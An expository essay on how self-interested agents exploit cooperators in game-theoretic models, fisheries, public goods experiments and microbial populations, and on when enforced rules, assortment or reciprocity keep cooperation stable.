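# How optimising agents exploit cooperative partners, and whether institutions must constrain them

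## What does it mean to exploit a cooperative partner?

Cooperation, in biology as in economics, means giving something up to benefit somebody else. Bacteria release molecules that collect iron for every cell nearby, worker ants raise their queen's offspring, and fishing crews leave part of the catch in the sea so that there will be fish next year. All these arrangements are vulnerable because a member can take the benefit without giving anything up. That member gets ahead of its neighbours, at least for a while, but if enough members do the same, the benefit may disappear.

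Can a group of cooperators survive members who maximise only their own output, and if so, how? Biologists ask this about microbes and insect colonies, economists about taxpayers and fishing fleets, and computer scientists have begun to ask it about groups of AI agents. One answer is that such groups stay stable only if somebody enforces limits. Another is that cooperators can protect themselves by leaving bad partners or refusing to serve them. A third is that rules eventually fail unless the agents also care about one another.

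### Cooperators, optimisers and free riders

A cooperator is an agent that pays a cost to benefit a partner or a group. Biologists also consider why a trait evolved. *The evolution of cheating in viruses* (Leeks, West and Ghoul, 2021) counts a trait as cooperation only if it evolved at least partly because of the benefit to others. This excludes accidental benefits, so an elephant whose dung feeds beetles is not cooperating with them.

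An optimising agent acts to increase its own output and gives no weight to the collective. Output means whatever counts as success for that agent, such as offspring for a microbe, money for a player in a laboratory game or a score for a program. Economists' standard assumption has long been that people are agents of this kind. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) describe such people as pursuing only their own material payoff and able to reason backwards from the end of a game to its beginning.

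Exploitation means taking the benefits that cooperators produce while withholding one's own contribution, leaving the cooperators worse off. Leeks and colleagues describe a laboratory test that compares how a suspected cheat and a cooperator grow separately and together. A cheat grows more slowly than the cooperator when each is alone, outgrows the cooperator when they share a dish, and leaves the cooperator worse off than it was alone. Bacteria that make no siderophores, the molecules that scavenge iron, can live this way on siderophores from their neighbours.

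Definitions of exploitation vary, and the differences matter when reading the biological literature. Schaal, Manhes and Velicer (2024), in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, use "exploitation" whenever one strain gains from a social interaction, whether or not the other loses. They reserve "defection" for a strain that contributes little even among its own kind, and "cheating" for a defector that gains an advantage over a cooperator by exploiting it. Two strains that both cooperate well can exploit each other in this broad sense without endangering cooperation, because whichever gains ground is still a cooperator. *Cheaters must prosper*, a review of partnerships between species, also ties cheating to relative fitness, because the evolutionary threat comes from cheats that spread. Partners that give little and gain nothing extra by it are poor partners, but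 they will not take over the population.

A free rider, which biologists call a "cheat", exploits a good that a whole group shares. *Preschoolers are sensitive to free riding in a public goods game* gives the example of public television in Germany, where households owe a fee but can watch without paying it.

Exploiting a cooperative partner does not require malice or even awareness. Some biologists dislike the word "cheating" because it suggests intent. Ghoul, Griffin and West defend it in *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating* by treating the individual as a maximising agent, whatever its mental state. A bacterium that has lost the gene for a shared molecule leaves more descendants than its neighbours without deciding anything, so the next generation contains more bacteria like it. Leeks and colleagues write that games of the kind economists study "do not require individuals to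 make decisions"; individuals need only be able to evolve to invest different amounts.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

The simplest model of the problem has two players. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get only token sentences on firearms charges.

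Tanya and Cinque each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, so game theorists call confessing a dominant move. Yet if both confess, both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. Any two-player game is a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) goes to a lone defector, R (reward) to each of two cooperators, P (punishment) to each of two defectors, and S (sucker) to a lone cooperator. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome from which no player can do better by changing only its own move.

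Ordinary trade has this structure too. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one. Each prefers the other's cap to their own, but would most like to have both. Each does better by keeping their own cap and hoping the other hands one over, although both prefer a swap to no swap.

With more than two players the standard model is the public goods game. Fehr and Gächter put people in groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens. Each player decided, at the same time as the others, how many tokens to put into a common project and how many to keep. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who had put in nothing. A player who gives g tokens to a project that receives G tokens in all therefore ends with

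20 − g + 0.4 × G.

A player who gives one token gets 0.4 back, a net loss of 0.6, while the group gets 1.6, a net gain of 0.6. So a player who cares only about its own total gives nothing, whatever it expects the others to do, but the group does best if everybody gives everything. Pfattheicher and Keller (2014) used the same numbers in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*. They calculated that each player ends with 32 tokens if all contribute, while a lone free rider ends with 44 and leaves the other three with 24 each.

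| Players who contribute all 20 | Each contributor ends with | Each withholder ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A single free rider gains 12 tokens compared with full cooperation, while the other three lose 8 each. Those three still have 24 each, more than the 20 they would have if the project collapsed, so it can make sense for them to put up with one free rider. With two free riders, the remaining contributors get only 16 each, less than if nobody had contributed, so it no longer makes sense.

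The dilemma arises under Fehr and Gächter's general condition, a < 1 < na, where n is the number of players and a is what each of them receives per token in the project. If a were above 1, a player who cared only about its own tokens would contribute all 20, just as an altruistic player would. An optimising agent is harmless wherever its own gain and the group's coincide in this way. If the project multiplies contributions by 1.6 and splits the result evenly, each player gets back 0.4 per token in a group of four but only 0.1 in a group of sixteen, so a contributor loses more on each token as the group grows.

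*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) lists five conditions for diagnosing such traps. Two of them are that each agent does better by withholding, no matter what the others do, and that everyone would be better off if all cooperated. Together, these guarantee that a single round has only one equilibrium, which is worse for everyone than full cooperation. Dasdan lists difficulty of enforcement separately, which seems right because a group can have bad incentives and still have a way to remedy them.

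### Partners, stocks and outsiders

Three kinds of harm are easy to confuse. Bill exploits Rose if he takes her cap and keeps his own. The free rider in the project exploits three partners at once by not contributing to a common good.

People can also do harm by taking too much from a common-pool resource, a stock that many can use and that shrinks with each unit taken. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 with the example of a pasture open to all, where each herdsman keeps all the income from an extra cow but bears only a share of the damage to the grass. The incentives differ from those in the token game in ways that matter for policy. In the token game, a player who withholds 20 tokens gains 12 no matter how many others contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on the pasture, the temptation to graze more grows as others hold back, because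 only those who graze benefit from good grass. Total restraint isn't the best outcome either, since an empty pasture feeds nobody, so a rule that kept everyone off the land would go too far.

Collusion is cooperation among some agents at the expense of outsiders. Tanya and Cinque collude when they both stay silent, because the public would rather see bank robbers convicted. Sellers who agree to keep prices high collude against their customers in the same way. An agent that stops cooperating in these cases for its own profit benefits outsiders, so a high level of cooperation within a group doesn't prove that the group does any good.

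### Four possible sources of stability

If withholding always earns more within a group, something has to change the payoffs. The token game shows how each of four candidates would do this.

Assortment is the tendency of cooperators to interact with other cooperators more often than they would by chance. Inside any mixed group, a withholder finishes 20 tokens ahead of a contributor. But if contributors play only with contributors and withholders only with withholders, the contributors get 32 each and the withholders 20. *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (2009) treats assortment as the most fundamental requirement for altruism to evolve, because whether a gene for helping spreads depends on how much help its carriers receive from those around them. Assortment occurs most often among relatives, since they tend to carry the same genes.

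Partner response is a cooperator's own defence, such as leaving, choosing another partner or withholding benefits. Game theorists model the simplest form by adding a third move to the prisoner's dilemma, staying out, which gives each player less than mutual cooperation and more than mutual defection. A player who expects betrayal then does best to stay out. This protects the cooperator but does not start cooperation, because if both players stay out, neither gains by returning alone. Repeated play gives a cooperator more leverage. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play the dilemma a hundred times in a row. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, described a strategy of cooperating until the partner defects and then never cooperating again. Two players who follow it are in equilibrium, provided the game has no known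 last round.

An enforced constraint limits what agents can do, or what they can gain by doing it, regardless of what they want. It can prevent a harmful act by making it impossible, or deter the act by penalising it afterwards. An experimenter could prevent free riding by collecting all 20 tokens from every player at the start, or deter it by fining each withholder 13 tokens, which is more than the 12 gained by withholding.

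The remaining candidate is the agents' own concern for others. A prosocial agent's goals give weight to the welfare of others. For each token contributed, the giver loses a net 0.6 tokens and the other three players gain 1.2 in total, so a player who values their tokens more than half as much as its own will contribute everything, even without a rule requiring it.

In *Public goods games, altruism, and evolution*, Alger (2010) studied how much altruism evolution would sustain among people paired by chance or preference for a single public goods game. The stable degree of altruism rises with assortment, the tendency of similar people to be paired, but always stays below it. Under purely random matching, the stable attitude is spite, and even selfishness needs some assortment to survive. So where natural selection sets agents' goals, their concern for others depends on who meets whom. The result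 does not constrain a designer who can set an agent's goals directly.

### What counts as governing by constraint

Constraint-based governance means running a group through constraints that an institution enforces. An institution is a set of shared rules with someone or something that applies them. A fishing quota with inspectors qualifies, but a notice asking people to fish less does not, nor does an instruction to an AI agent to share fairly if nothing happens when the agent ignores it.

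The boundary between enforced constraint and partner response is disputed, because a cooperator who walks away also limits what the exploiter can gain. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, argue that at every level of life, from genes to societies, cooperation often relies on mechanisms that suppress selfish behaviour and are hard to detect. Two other biologists, Engelhardt and Taborsky, agreed with the core argument but objected to its use of the word "enforcement". Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020) rejected the objection in *Reply to: Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful*. A broad term may do no harm in biology, but if every loss a cheat suffers counts as enforcement, then cooperation needs enforced constraints almost by definition. It is better to distinguish the two by who acts. A partner who responds protects its own interests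 in its own dealings, while an institution applies a rule to every member, including those who have no quarrel with each other.

Peer punishment falls between the two. In some of Fehr and Gächter's games, players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each player chose whether to punish, which looks like partner response, but the experimenters had built the means of punishing into the game. *Sanctions as honest signals* distinguishes peer punishment from punishment by public institutions, and notes that peer punishment leaves two questions open: why anyone should punish when doing so leaves them worse off, and what keeps people from punishing cooperators. Leaving punishment to specialists creates another problem, because an enforcer can also be an optimising agent. *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement* (Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer, 2023) points out that enforcers strong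 enough to punish may also be strong enough to take from their clients and give nothing back.

### Three meanings of "stable"

People who say that a cooperative system is stable may mean that cooperators persist, that cooperation stays high, or that the resource survives. One of these can be true without the others. *Equilibria and oscillations in cheat–cooperator dynamics* describes populations in which one type takes over completely, others in which cheats and cooperators settle at a steady proportion, and others in which their numbers rise and fall. When the numbers rise and fall, cooperators persist but the level of cooperation keeps changing. Cooperators also persist if they settle at one in twenty of the population, though there is then very little cooperation.

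The condition of a shared resource doesn't always show whether its users followed the rules or exercised restraint. A fleet can keep to its quota and still wipe out the fish stock if the quota is too generous. A pasture can stay green under herdsmen who show no restraint, provided there are few enough of them. Hardin acknowledged that a small number of cows does negligible damage.

A population's behaviour is "evolutionarily stable", in the technical sense, if rare newcomers who behave differently cannot invade. The outcome may still be bad. In a token game, a lone contributor among three withholders ends with 8 tokens while they get 28 each, so a population in which nobody contributes and everyone ends with 20 can be very stable.

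## When does exploitation bring down a cooperative system?

Game theorists usually use the donation game to study whether a few defectors in a cooperative population will lead everyone to defect. The game is a prisoner's dilemma that needs only two numbers. A cooperator bears a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b, while a defector bears no cost and gives no benefit.

### Why defectors take over a mixed population

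If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and a share x of the population cooperates, a defector meets a cooperator with probability x and earns xb on average. A cooperator also receives xb on average but gives up c, so it earns xb − c. The defector therefore earns c more, whether cooperators are common or rare.

The replicator equation turns this gap into change over time. It assumes that a type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average, either because successful individuals leave more offspring or because others copy them. The average payoff here is x(b − c), and a cooperator falls short of it by c(1 − x). Multiplying by the cooperators' share gives

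rate of change of x = −c × x × (1 − x).

This is negative whenever both types are present, so the cooperators' share falls towards zero. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) also concludes from the same game that individual selection alone cannot produce cooperation.

The benefit b drops out of the equation because help reaches both types equally. Making help more valuable therefore raises everyone's earnings without slowing the decline. The average payoff falls with x, so defectors make the population poorer as they spread.

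The decline can be hard to notice at first. If c is 0.1 per generation and 1% of the population initially defects, 93% still cooperate after 20 generations, but only 50% do after 46 and 1% after 92.

### When cooperators mostly meet cooperators

Assortment changes the result because it steers some of the benefit back to cooperators. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) uses a simple version, in which each individual plays its own type with probability r and a random member of its group otherwise. A cooperator then earns rb + (1 − r)xb − c and a defector earns (1 − r)xb. The cooperator is ahead by rb − c, so

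rate of change of x = (rb − c) × x × (1 − x).

Cooperators now spread whenever rb exceeds c. If b is 3 and c is 1, r must be above one third. *Evolution of Cooperation* recounts that the biologist William Hamilton reached the same condition for help among relatives, where r is how closely they are related.

*Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* (Shou, 2015) gives an example with twelve individuals in two groups of six. A cooperator leaves one offspring and lets each of its five groupmates leave one more. A cheat leaves two offspring and helps nobody.

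| Group | Cooperators before | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cheats | 1 of 6 | 1 of 16 |
| Mostly cooperators | 5 of 6 | 25 of 32 |
| Both together | 6 of 12 | 26 of 48 |

The cooperators' share falls within each group but rises from 50% to 54% overall, because the cooperative group ends up twice as large as the other. The rule rb > c predicts this. Helping costs one offspring (c = 1) and gives five to others (b = 5). On average, two thirds of a cooperator's groupmates cooperate, compared with one third of a cheat's. *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* defines r as a measure of how well an individual's own type predicts its partners' types. Here r is the difference between those two fractions, one third, so rb is 1.67, which is greater than c. If each group had started with three cooperators, their overall share would have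 fallen to 18 of 48, or 37.5%.

The gain does not last if the groups stay separate, because cheats keep becoming more common in both. The groups have to break up and form new ones that again differ in their proportion of cheats. Shou points out that the new groups differ in this way when a single individual founds each one, because each group then consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of cheats.

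### Repeated meetings, and how reciprocity decays

Cooperators can also gain from meeting the same partner repeatedly, provided they respond to what it does. The best-known way to respond is tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy the partner's last move. Suppose that after every round the pair meets again with probability w, which makes the average number of rounds 1/(1 − w). Two tit-for-tat players earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each. A defector who meets one of them earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore resists defectors if

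(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

With b at 3 and c at 1, a chance of meeting again (w) above one third is enough to protect cooperation, but only where it already exists. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses c to every new partner and gains nothing, so universal defection is stable too. To spread, tit-for-tat players must first make up more than c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)) of the population, which is one in eighteen if w is 0.9.

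Cooperation also becomes harder to sustain as the cost of helping, c, approaches the benefit, b. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) notes that when c equals b, helping only moves payoff from one player to the other. No strategy can then make cooperation a best reply, however long its memory.

Reciprocity is vulnerable even when the benefit is large. While there are no defectors, a player who always cooperates does exactly as well as one who plays tit-for-tat, so the number of unconditional cooperators drifts up and down by chance. If it drifts high enough, a defector can invade by exploiting them. With b at 3, c at 1 and w at 0.9, the threshold is 63% of the population. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, saw this sequence in simulated populations of 20. They also found that simulations with only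 tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection overstate how much cooperation evolves. Cooperation fell modestly when they allowed every strategy that responds to the partner's last move.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion, in which a harmless new strategy makes it possible for a harmful one to invade. If the rules don't limit the possible strategies, every equilibrium of the repeated game can be invaded this way. Their simulations agreed with this theoretical result. Defection can also be invaded indirectly, so the population cycles between cooperation and defection, and cleverer players would not end the cycling.

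How much this matters depends on how long the cooperative spells last. A population could cooperate nearly all the time and still collapse now and then, so the 2026 paper's more hopeful title is compatible with García and van Veelen's result. Some strategies also make it harder for unconditional cooperators to spread by drift. A "win-stay, lose-shift" player repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. If it defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it gets a good payoff and keeps defecting, so the unconditional cooperator no longer does equally well. García and van Veelen note that win-stay, lose-shift beats tit-for-tat when players make occasional mistakes, although unconditional defectors can still invade it.

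### Extortion

Players can also use repetition to exploit their partners. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found strategies that let a player keep most of the proceeds while making full cooperation the partner's most profitable reply. They used the conventional payoffs of 5 for a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator.

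Their extortioner remembers only the previous round. In one example, it cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after a round in which it alone cooperated, and 7/26 after a round in which only the partner did. It never cooperates after mutual defection. With these probabilities, the extortioner's average gain over the mutual-defection payoff is three times the partner's, whatever the partner does.

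A partner who always defects against this extortioner gets 1 point per round. One who always cooperates gets about 1.91, the most any partner can get against it, while the extortioner defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and gets 3.73. Together they get 5.64, not far below the 6 they would get from full mutual cooperation, so an observer who looked only at total output would see little wrong.

Press and Dyson then simulated partners that kept making small changes to raise their own score. These partners learned to cooperate fully in every run against an extortioner that demanded five times their surplus, earning 1.59 points while the extortioner earned 3.94. As the extortion factor grows, the partner's best payoff falls towards 1 and its reason to cooperate disappears, which limits how much an extortioner can demand.

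A partner who understands the situation can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. This hurts both players, and it works only if the extortioner notices and is willing to change. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against extortionate computer programs. When the games were long and the players knew they faced a computer, more than half of the programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

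Extortion does less well in a large population, because successful extortioners multiply and start to meet each other. Neither cooperates after mutual defection, so they get stuck defecting and earn 1 point each. Adami and Hintze (2012) showed in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that extortion is therefore not evolutionarily stable. They also tested a related strategy that holds any partner's score at 2. It beat win-stay, lose-shift in every match, by about 2.45 to 2, but win-stay, lose-shift players earned 3 with one another and drove it extinct whatever the starting shares.

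Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortioners can help cooperation begin. They do no worse than defectors in a population of defectors, so they can spread there by chance and end the defectors' dominance. The cooperative strategy win-stay, lose-shift then takes over.

Partners have reason to worry about extortion in three exceptional cases. Hilbe and colleagues found that it persists in populations of about ten or fewer, where outscoring a partner matters more than getting a high score. It also succeeds when the extortioners belong to a separate population that adapts more slowly than their partners', because they never play each other and their partners do the adjusting. In one simulation of hosts and the microbes living inside them, the slowly evolving hosts took more than 90% of the surplus. Adami and Hintze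 add a third case, in which extortioners recognise and spare their own kind. They expect that advantage to be brief, because other players can evolve ways around the recognition.

### Where exploiters and cooperators coexist

Exploitation does not always spread to the whole population. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* describes the snowdrift game, in which a snowdrift blocks John and Bill's car. Getting home is worth b to each, and clearing the road takes effort c, which is less than b. If both shovel, they split the effort and each gets b − c/2. If only one shovels, he gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither does, both get nothing.

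Each would rather let the other shovel, but each would also rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Shirking therefore pays when most people shovel, and shovelling pays when most people shirk. The population settles where both earn the same, which happens when the share of cooperators is

1 − c/(2b − c),

the figure given in *The Effect of a Random Drift on Mixed and Pure Strategies* (2007). With b at 3 and c at 1, 80% shovel. The average payoff is then 2.4, compared with 2.5 if everyone shovelled, so exploitation costs this population only 4% of what it could have. Budding yeast that digest sugar outside their cells face a similar trade-off.

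Even when cooperators and defectors coexist, larger groups can end up with no cooperators much more often. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (2024) extends the game to any number of players and finds that a mixture of cooperators and defectors is still the only stable outcome as long as b exceeds c. But if each car holds ten people and those who shovel split the work equally, only about 19% of the population shovels, with the same costs and benefits. Nobody shovels in 13% of the cars, compared with 4% when each car holds two people.

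Whether exploitation brings down a cooperative system depends on whether a lone cooperator still comes out ahead. In the snowdrift game, if shovelling alone takes more effort than getting home is worth, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and the shovellers disappear. *Evolution of Cooperation* also describes this change. The presence of free riders is therefore not enough to predict collapse, because exploitation will limit itself if the last few cooperators still gain by contributing.

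### How one overuser can empty a commons

A shared stock can collapse even if most of its users show restraint. Suppose five crews fish from a stock of 100 tonnes. After each round's catch, whatever is left doubles, up to a maximum of 100 tonnes. If each crew takes 10 tonnes, they leave 50, the stock returns to 100, and they can keep fishing at this rate indefinitely.

Now let one crew take 20 while the other four keep to 10.

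| Round | Stock at the start | The crews want | Left after fishing | Stock after regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

If the overuser gets its full 20 tonnes in the last round, it finishes with 60 tonnes and the others with 25 each. A crew that takes 10 tonnes a round from a stock that lasts has 60 after six rounds and pulls ahead in the seventh. Even a purely selfish crew should therefore hold back if the others do too and it is patient, meaning that it values a tonne in the next round at more than 79% of a tonne now.

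The condition about the other crews fails most easily, because restraint is worthwhile only if it saves the stock, and one crew can't do that alone. If one crew is already taking 20 tonnes, a second that sticks to 10 gets a total of 25 before the fish run out, while a second that also takes 20 gets 40.

The threat of retaliation makes overuse less attractive, but if it fails to deter, carrying it out destroys the stock a round sooner. If the other four respond to the first overuse by taking as much as they can, the fish are gone in the second round, and the overuser ends with 36 tonnes instead of 60. The four who retaliate get 26 each, one more than if they had kept to 10, so they gain by carrying out the threat.

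The quota of 10 also leaves no margin for error. If the overuser takes 20 once and then returns to 10, the stock still falls from 80 to 60 to 20 and runs out in the fourth round. The crews could save it by taking only 6 each in the second round. With a permanent quota of 9, the stock would have survived one double catch without an emergency cut.

Restraint gets harder as the number of users grows because, as Dasdan explains, if the private gain and the total damage from overuse are fixed, each of N users bears only about 1/N of the damage it causes. In the fishery, suppose that fifty crews take 1 tonne each and one of them takes 2. The stock now lasts until the sixth round, and the overuser collects 12 tonnes. A restrained crew would need twelve rounds to catch as much, so holding back is worthwhile only for a crew that values a tonne next round at more than 89% of a tonne now. Mistakes also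 become more likely. If each crew keeps to its quota 99% of the time, all five crews do so in 95% of rounds, but all fifty in only 61%.

### How large a fine has to be

An outside authority can change these incentives by penalising the harmful act. In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, a player who withholds a token gains 0.6 tokens compared with contributing it. If an inspector detects withholding with probability p and charges a fine F for each withheld token, withholding no longer pays when

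p × F > 0.6.

With a 30% chance of detection, the break-even fine is 2 tokens for each token withheld. A higher fine deters a player who cares only about average earnings, so the fine for withholding all 20 tokens would have to be more than 40 tokens.

The fine needed to deter withholding may be more than the player has. If nobody contributes, everyone ends the round with 20 tokens, so the fine cannot exceed 1 per withheld token and the inspector must catch more than 60% of withholding. A lone free rider among three contributors ends with 44 tokens and can pay up to 2.2 per withheld token, so the inspector needs to catch only 28%. Fines are therefore easiest to enforce when most players already contribute.

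Mistaken fines also weaken the deterrent. If the inspector fines contributors 10% of the time, contributing lowers the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, and the fine has to exceed 3 instead of 2.

Limited enforcement capacity can create two stable outcomes from the same rules. Suppose that the inspector always catches a withholder if there is one, but can fine only one player per round, at 1 token for each token withheld. A lone withholder gains 12 tokens and loses 20, so once everyone complies, nobody has a reason to stop, and the inspector never issues a fine. If all four players withhold, each still gains 12 tokens by withholding but expects to lose only 5 in fines, so nobody has a reason to start contributing. Two withholders are enough to move the group from full compliance to full withholding. Either of them would give up 12 tokens by contributing again and save only 10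 in expected fines, so both keep withholding, and the other two players do better by joining them.

### When enforcement rises and falls with cooperation

Authorities tend to crack down when violations spread and relax when violations become rare. *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (Ke, Yu and colleagues, 2025) models this feedback. Punishment takes away part of what a defector gains from a cooperator, and a fraction of the amount taken goes to the cooperator as compensation. In one set of simulations, punishment grew stronger whenever defectors outnumbered cooperators and weaker whenever the reverse was true. The payoffs were 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a cooperator, and −0.6 for cooperating with a defector.

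| Fraction paid to the cooperator | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Everyone defects, with punishment at its maximum |
| 0.4 | Cooperation and punishment rise and fall in a lasting cycle |
| 0.6 | They cycle, and the size of the swings depends on the starting point |
| 0.8 | Half the population cooperates, with punishment at 44% of its maximum |

In the top row, cooperation cannot recover even though maximum punishment leaves a defector with nothing to gain from exploiting a cooperator. The few remaining cooperators still lose 0.2 each time they meet a defector. Raising the compensation to 0.4 turns that loss into a gain of 0.2. Punishing exploiters was therefore not enough in this model, and the first cooperators also needed enough compensation to offset their losses.

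None of the four outcomes is full cooperation, because enforcers punish less as soon as cooperators are in the majority, while the temptation to defect remains. Full cooperation is stable in this model only if exploiting a cooperator yields a lower payoff than cooperating with one. When Ke and colleagues lowered the payoff for exploitation from 2 to 0.9 and set compensation at 0.2, full cooperation and full defection both became stable, and the starting point determined which one the system reached.

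A rule that nobody breaks can look the same as a rule that is no longer enforced, because neither produces penalties. The inspector who never issues a fine can still issue one, which is why nobody withholds their contribution. In the model by Ke and colleagues, the capacity to punish shrinks when people behave well, and exploitation returns. A low number of penalties is therefore no reason to remove the means of imposing them.

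*Tripartite System Dynamics of Cooperation Ecological Resources and Adaptive Regulation* (Liu, Li and Hua, 2026) adds a shared resource to the feedback. Free riding is tempting while the resource is plentiful, and cooperation becomes more attractive as the resource runs down. Regulators tighten control when either the resource or the level of cooperation falls below a target. For some settings, this produces a "crackdown-rebound" trap, in which stricter control restores cooperation and the resource, the regulators ease off, and free riding returns.

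The model also has a stable state with full cooperation, a full resource and almost no intervention by the regulators. This state requires pressure from other cooperators to outweigh the gain from exploiting them, so informal punishment replaces intervention by the regulators. Liu and colleagues assume that applying this pressure doesn't reduce the cooperators' own payoffs. If it did, each would do better by leaving the job to others, a problem economists call second-order free riding, and the state would be harder to maintain than in the model.

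At other settings, the regulators work at full strength and the resource is abundant, but nobody cooperates. The penalties are too small to change anyone's behaviour, but the regulators replenish the resource faster than the free riders deplete it.

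## How do microbes and partner species cope with cheats?

Many microbes share products that take resources to make, and they have no regulator to fine free riders. Budding yeast is the best-known laboratory case. When glucose runs out, yeast cells can live on sucrose (table sugar) by secreting invertase, an enzyme that splits it into glucose and fructose. Most of these sugars drift away to other cells, including cheats that save resources by making no invertase.

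### Yeast that share their sugar

In 2009 the physicist Jeff Gore and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology grew producers and cheats together. As MIT News reported in *The games microbes play*, the two types settled into a stable mixture whatever proportions they started in. This happens because a producer keeps about 1% of the sugar it makes, while the other 99% diffuses away. Cheats grow faster when producers are common and free glucose is plentiful, but when producers are rare, the 1% that each keeps puts it ahead. These are the payoffs of a snowdrift game. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation in a microbial population* (2024), a later study of yeast, found that cooperation spreads when producers keep more of the product for themselves.

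The cheats do little harm until conditions get worse. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, diluted yeast cultures 667-fold into fresh sucrose every day. Cultures of producers alone settled at about 59,600 cells per microlitre, and cultures with cheats at about 57,800, only 3% fewer, even though just 8.6% of their cells made invertase. After a single day of 32,000-fold dilution, all six producer-only cultures recovered and all six mixed cultures died out.

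After the shock, a mixed culture probably had too few producers to build up the glucose that the population needed to grow. It had about 5,000 producers per microlitre before the shock, a twelfth as many as a pure culture, and roughly one in every six microlitres afterwards.

The speed of the change also mattered. When Sanchez and Gore suddenly raised the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold and left it there, five of six mixed cultures died. When they made the same change in two steps ten days apart, all six survived. Pure cultures survived both treatments. In cultures that started with too few cells, the producers' share rose while the population was dying out, so a rising share of cooperators does not prove that a system is recovering.

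*A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) shows through experiments and a mathematical model that a yeast population can do better with some cheats than with producers alone.

### Do bacteria poison their cheats?

Some bacterial populations fare worse. When cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starve, they gather in groups of tens of thousands, and a small minority turn into hardy spores. Some mutants make few spores on their own but more than their share in a mixed group. Schaal and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which such mutants spread quickly and sometimes caused population crashes or extinction.

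*Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects people, is a more contested case. To feed on casein, a milk protein, its cells must release enzymes that digest it outside the cell. They begin releasing them when chemical signals from their neighbours are strong enough, a process called quorum sensing. Mutants that cannot detect the signal release little enzyme and live off what the others digest. *Quorum-sensing and cheating in bacterial biofilms* (Popat, Crusz and colleagues, 2012) found that these cheats slow a population's growth and make its biofilms (the layers in which bacteria live on surfaces) thinner and more vulnerable to antibiotics. Yet in casein cultures that start with 1% cheats, the cheats usually level off at around 20%.

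*Conditional quorum-sensing induction of a cyanide-insensitive terminal oxidase* (Yan, Asfahl and colleagues, 2019) attributes the control of cheats to cyanide. Quorum sensing switches on cyanide production, and in the experiments it also helped switch on an enzyme that protects cells against cyanide. Cheats don't respond to the quorum-sensing signal, so they lacked this protection. The dose that killed half the cells was about 470 micromolar for cooperators and 60 for cheats. When the researchers deleted the protective enzyme from the cooperators, cheats went from 1% to about half of the population within three days. After the fifth day, too few cooperators remained to keep the culture going.

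A few months earlier, *Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide* (Smith, Cozart and colleagues, 2019) had reached the opposite conclusion. Cheats grew just as well beside cooperators that made cyanide as beside mutants that could not. Adding cyanide at 100 micromolar slowed cheats and cooperators equally, whereas Yan and colleagues found a 3.5-fold difference in survival at that concentration. Smith and colleagues also found that cyanide itself turns on resistance genes, even without quorum sensing. They detected no cyanide in well-aerated cultures like those used in the original work on policing.

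Deleting the cooperators' protection against cyanide doesn't show whether cyanide polices cheats, because unprotected cooperators would decline relative to cheats even if cyanide did the cheats no harm. Better evidence for policing is that cheats also increased when Yan and colleagues left out ammonium, which the bacteria need to make cyanide. But leaving out a nutrient may have other effects. Smith and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by removing only a gene for making cyanide, although their experiment lasted three days at most.

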